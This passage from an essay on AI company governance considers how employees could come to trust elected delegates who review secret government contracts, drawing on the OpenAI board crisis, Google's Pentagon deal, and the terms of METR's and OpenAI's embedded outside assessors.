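Suppose employees think there is a 10% chance of a serious misuse in a given year and a 30% chance that leaders have captured the delegates. Captured delegates always report that nothing is wrong, while honest ones notice a misuse 95% of the time. If there is a misuse, the chance of a clean report is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.335. If there isn't, a clean report is certain. Employees who read a clean report should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of misuse from 10% to about 3.6%, which is 0.1 × 0.335 / (0.1 × 0.335 + 0.9). They would lower it to 0.6% if they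 were sure the delegates were honest, but only to 8.3% if they thought there was an 80% chance of capture.

A long run of clean reports can make delegates harder to believe. In this example, honest delegates would have only about a 37% chance (0.905¹⁰) of going ten years without an adverse finding, while captured delegates would be certain to do so. Employees who initially put the chance of capture at 30% should raise it to about 54% after ten clean years, unless they decide that misuse is rarer than they had thought. One adverse finding would clear the delegates completely in this example, but it would count for less in practice, because leaders might let captured delegates criticise a minor contract to make them look independent.

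### What makes a clean report informative

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when an adviser can mislead without penalty, the listener learns less from the adviser as their interests diverge. One remedy is to penalize delegates who falsely reassure staff. Suppose a delegate expects a promotion worth $50,000 for hiding a misuse and sees a 10% chance that someone will expose the lie. Lying pays unless exposure would cost the delegate more than $500,000.

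Few companies could impose such a penalty on an employee, but severe penalties for false reports have a precedent. Since 2002, chief executives of listed US companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years. Delegates could likewise sign their reports by name, and an outside arbitrator could make them repay bonuses if they lied. The penalty should apply only to deliberate falsehood, because delegates who also risked punishment for honest oversights would write reports too vague to be wrong.

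Raising the chance of exposure is easier than raising the penalty. Suppose a company has 200 government contracts and the delegates have hidden problems in five of them. An outside lawyer who rereads 20 contracts chosen at random has a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the lawyer would recognise the problem, a delegate no longer gains by lying once exposure would cost them about $122,000. Over five yearly checks, the chance of picking at least one rises to 93%, provided the same five contracts stay in force. The lawyer must draw the sample from the company's full list, because captured delegates would leave the problem contracts off any list they supplied.

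Employees also have more reason to believe a clean report if one of the delegates who signed it had hoped to find a problem. If a union's nominee who has campaigned against military contracts signs it, leaders could have obtained a false report only by winning over a known opponent. A report that finds a problem is likewise more convincing when the sales team's delegate supports it. But opponents can make deals, and the union's nominee might overlook one contract in return for a concession on another.

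Staff can learn something from a delegate's silence only if the delegate was free to speak. Dick Cheney said that nobody had objected in the secret briefings on the NSA's eavesdropping, but a member of Congress who objected could not have told the public at the time. Each delegate should be able to publish a signed dissent, even if they can say only that they disagree and that a secret prevents them from explaining why.

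### OpenAI's board in November 2023

People can also distrust an alarm if those who raise it don't explain it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

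Like staff delegates, these directors were a small group acting on information that the staff lacked. Employees had not elected them, however, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. They also had more power than any delegate is likely to get. They could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not keep the dismissal in place once nearly everyone who worked for the company sided against them.

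Some evidence suggests that the lack of an explanation mattered. The employees who signed the letter complained that the directors had never given them written evidence, despite many requests. Emmett Shear, whom the directors hired as interim chief executive, reportedly planned to leave unless they gave their reasons in writing. Shear had only just arrived, so he had little to gain from OpenAI's share price.

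Most of the staff had a great deal to gain from Altman's return. His removal had put in doubt a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, so employees risked little by threatening to quit, and some later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign the letter making that threat. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and knew the reasons, yet he signed too. A good explanation of the dismissal might have won over some employees, but it's impossible to tell how many.

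Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, gave her explanation later, in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had told very few people in advance because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. By then a law firm hired by OpenAI had concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review, so employees again had to trust a few people who had read the evidence.

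Delegates could avoid the directors' mistake by preparing an explanation before they act. If the evidence is secret, they could show it to ten employees chosen by lottery. These employees would promise to keep it secret, but would tell their colleagues whether it supported the finding. At the hypothetical leak rate of one person in 2,000 a year, ten extra readers would add about half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a leak. Staff would probably believe ten randomly chosen colleagues more readily than a board that refused to answer questions.

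### Assurances at Google

Before the Pentagon deal, Google's employees relied on senior people they respected. Managers had repeatedly reassured them, and Jeff Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Dean also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon was trying to intimidate. Employees had good reason to expect Google to refuse the deal, but it signed.

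The managers may well have believed what they said. They were predicting what the company would decide, and they could be sincere without knowing how the negotiations stood. They also seem to have had no duty to correct themselves when the prospects changed. A delegate's assurance should therefore give a date and name the records it covers. For example, delegates could write that on 1 March they had read every government contract the company had signed or was negotiating, and that none allowed a particular use. Leaders could still sign a new contract on 2 March, but employees would know that the assurance didn't cover it.

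Turner reports that after the deal, Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be literally true of the version Google adopted in February 2025, which had already dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. But an employee who remembered the 2018 version would have understood it differently.

In Google's defense, its leaders can argue that the contract kept the most important limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although these appear to be unenforceable. A company also can't easily brief thousands of people during a confidential negotiation. Turner discusses the argument that Google should "work with Western democracies" to "beat China", and answers that it could do so without giving in to every demand from President Trump. His account of what managers promised is one-sided, although another DeepMind researcher described similar assurances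 to Transformer.

Some employees resigned over the deal, but resignations are a poor measure of distrust. Sofia Liguori told Biddle that DeepMind had been "a dream company", but she wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She objected to the contracts and to the race to build general-purpose AI, so even an honest committee probably would not have persuaded her to stay. Turner's complaint is closer to distrust, since he accuses powerful people of breaking their ethical promises under pressure. Many employees who stopped believing those promises presumably kept their jobs, and nobody has counted them.

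### What surveys can show

Employees might trust elected representatives more than managers, but surveys tend to ask what kind of representation people want rather than whom they trust. *What Workers Want* (1999), by Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers, reports their 1994 survey of 2,408 employees of private US companies. Asked to choose between two kinds of employee organisation, 63% preferred one that management would cooperate with but that had no power to make decisions, and 22% preferred one with more power that management would oppose.

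The survey is from 1994, and employees of AI companies are better paid and harder to replace than most workers were then. If they have similar preferences, though, many would accept delegates who work closely with leaders. These delegates would get documents more easily but would also be more likely to adopt management's outlook.

High trust doesn't prove that representatives deserve it. Klaus Volkert held an elected post at Volkswagen throughout the ten years he took secret payments from management, and a survey of his voters then might have found that they trusted him. Surveys of people who used an ombuds office leave out everyone who stayed away for fear that the office would pass on what they said.

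No published survey seems to have covered whether employees would believe a works council, a union representative or an ombudsperson who reported on records the employees couldn't see. A company with delegates could have an outside body ask its staff anonymously every year whether they believe the delegates' reports. The outside body should also ask whether staff would take a serious concern to the delegates, since people may say they trust a committee and still not risk their careers by going to it.

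### METR's access at Anthropic

Like the delegates, METR, the nonprofit with six researchers inside Anthropic, has to convince people who can't see its evidence. Since October the six have been able to use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis but can require narrow redactions, and METR may tell readers whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material.

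METR's assessment of 5 November tested that arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

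For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader power than a right to make only narrow redactions. METR disclosed in its opening paragraph that most of its best evidence was missing, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

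A disclosure like this is useful because it can differ from one report to the next. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. A reader who compares the two statements knows to be more cautious about the November estimate. If METR had made neither statement, the reports would have looked equally well supported.

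METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Neither version was false, but only someone with access to both could correct the impression the public one left. Staff delegates could likewise compare a contract with the company's internal announcement of it.

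METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier risk report from the company did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report cited a staff survey that was badly framed and had too small a sample. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its agreement is easier to believe because it had been willing to disagree. The estimate of rapid progress is weaker evidence of independence, since a company that sells AI might be glad to have an outsider confirm it.

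SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A right to describe redactions is therefore worth little if using it too freely means losing access. METR did use it prominently, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, and its researchers have not lost that access. But one assessment can't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that seriously threatened its business.

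Others have asked to see the missing evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for the full assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

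Byrne replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee's members don't compete with Anthropic or depend on it for access. If they read the full version and agreed with METR, outsiders would have better reason to believe METR without learning any of the secrets themselves.

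### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders less access. Altman promised them "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

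The table compares the terms for two of these assessors with METR's terms at Anthropic. The Apollo entries come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
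| What the company may redact or ask to redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None described | Nothing learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
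| What the assessors may tell readers | Whether the company redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

Transluce must publish only results about released models, although it will study at least one that OpenAI uses internally. Readers of its report will therefore learn least about unreleased models, which outsiders already know least about. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so it can notice if the public version is misleading. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

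OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, though it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest rather than for their opinions. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot. Goodfire's position is less clear, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

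Apollo and METR are looking for models that misbehave, and Transluce is studying the tests OpenAI uses to find them. None of these assessors has the job of checking customers' contracts, so they could all honestly report finding no problem in a year when the company signed a contract most of its staff would hate. Employees should not take a good result from them as a sign that nobody is misusing the models.

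### A reporting rule for staff delegates

Staff delegates could adopt METR's rule with few changes. In each report, they would state how many records they had asked for, how many the company had refused, whether leaders had removed anything, and whether the conclusion depended on the missing material. For the invented border contract, the delegates might write: "We found one government use non-compliant. The company removed the customer's name and our reasons." Colleagues would know that there was a serious dispute and that leaders had chosen not to explain it.

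A yearly report like the one in Turner's Framework already includes how often someone restricted the delegates' access, but employees can't tell from a total whether a restriction mattered. One refusal that hid the only page explaining what a customer wanted could matter more than ten that covered passwords the delegates didn't need. METR's rule requires the evaluators to say whether a restriction mattered.

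Delegates should also have the protection that Apollo obtained, which would stop leaders from redacting a finding merely because it was embarrassing. Leaders would still be tempted to call an embarrassing finding confidential. OpenAI lets Transluce take such disputes to the board's committee. An outside arbitrator would be better for delegates, because the board may have approved the contract in question.

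Apollo's restriction on conversations would work badly for delegates. If a support worker told them that an army was using a model on drone footage, they could not publish this unless the company confirmed it or they found the support ticket themselves. Delegates with their own access to the tickets could often find it. Where no record existed, they should be able to say that an employee had raised a serious concern that they could neither confirm nor rule out, provided the wording didn't identify the employee.

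Employees would still have less information for checking the delegates than METR's readers have for checking METR. Outside researchers can test Anthropic's public models and compare its progress with other companies', which gives them a rough check on METR's estimate. An engineer at DeepMind has no public data on what the Pentagon does with Gemini. METR also has a reputation with other companies and the public to protect, while an employee who becomes a delegate may be known only to colleagues. Delegates would therefore need outside checks more than METR does. They would also need influence over what the company does, since staff will stop reading reports that never change anything. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) similarly warns that outside evaluators' work "may not amount to much" if companies ignore it when making decisions.

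Leaders might forbid the delegates to disclose that they were refused a record. Some internet companies prepared for secret government orders by regularly publishing a statement that they had received none, which they could drop if one arrived. Delegates could do the same by writing in every report that nobody had refused them a record or stopped them from disclosing a refusal. If the sentence disappeared, their colleagues would know to ask why. The company should agree to this in the delegates' charter before any dispute arises, because its lawyers could otherwise argue that leaving out the sentence discloses a secret.
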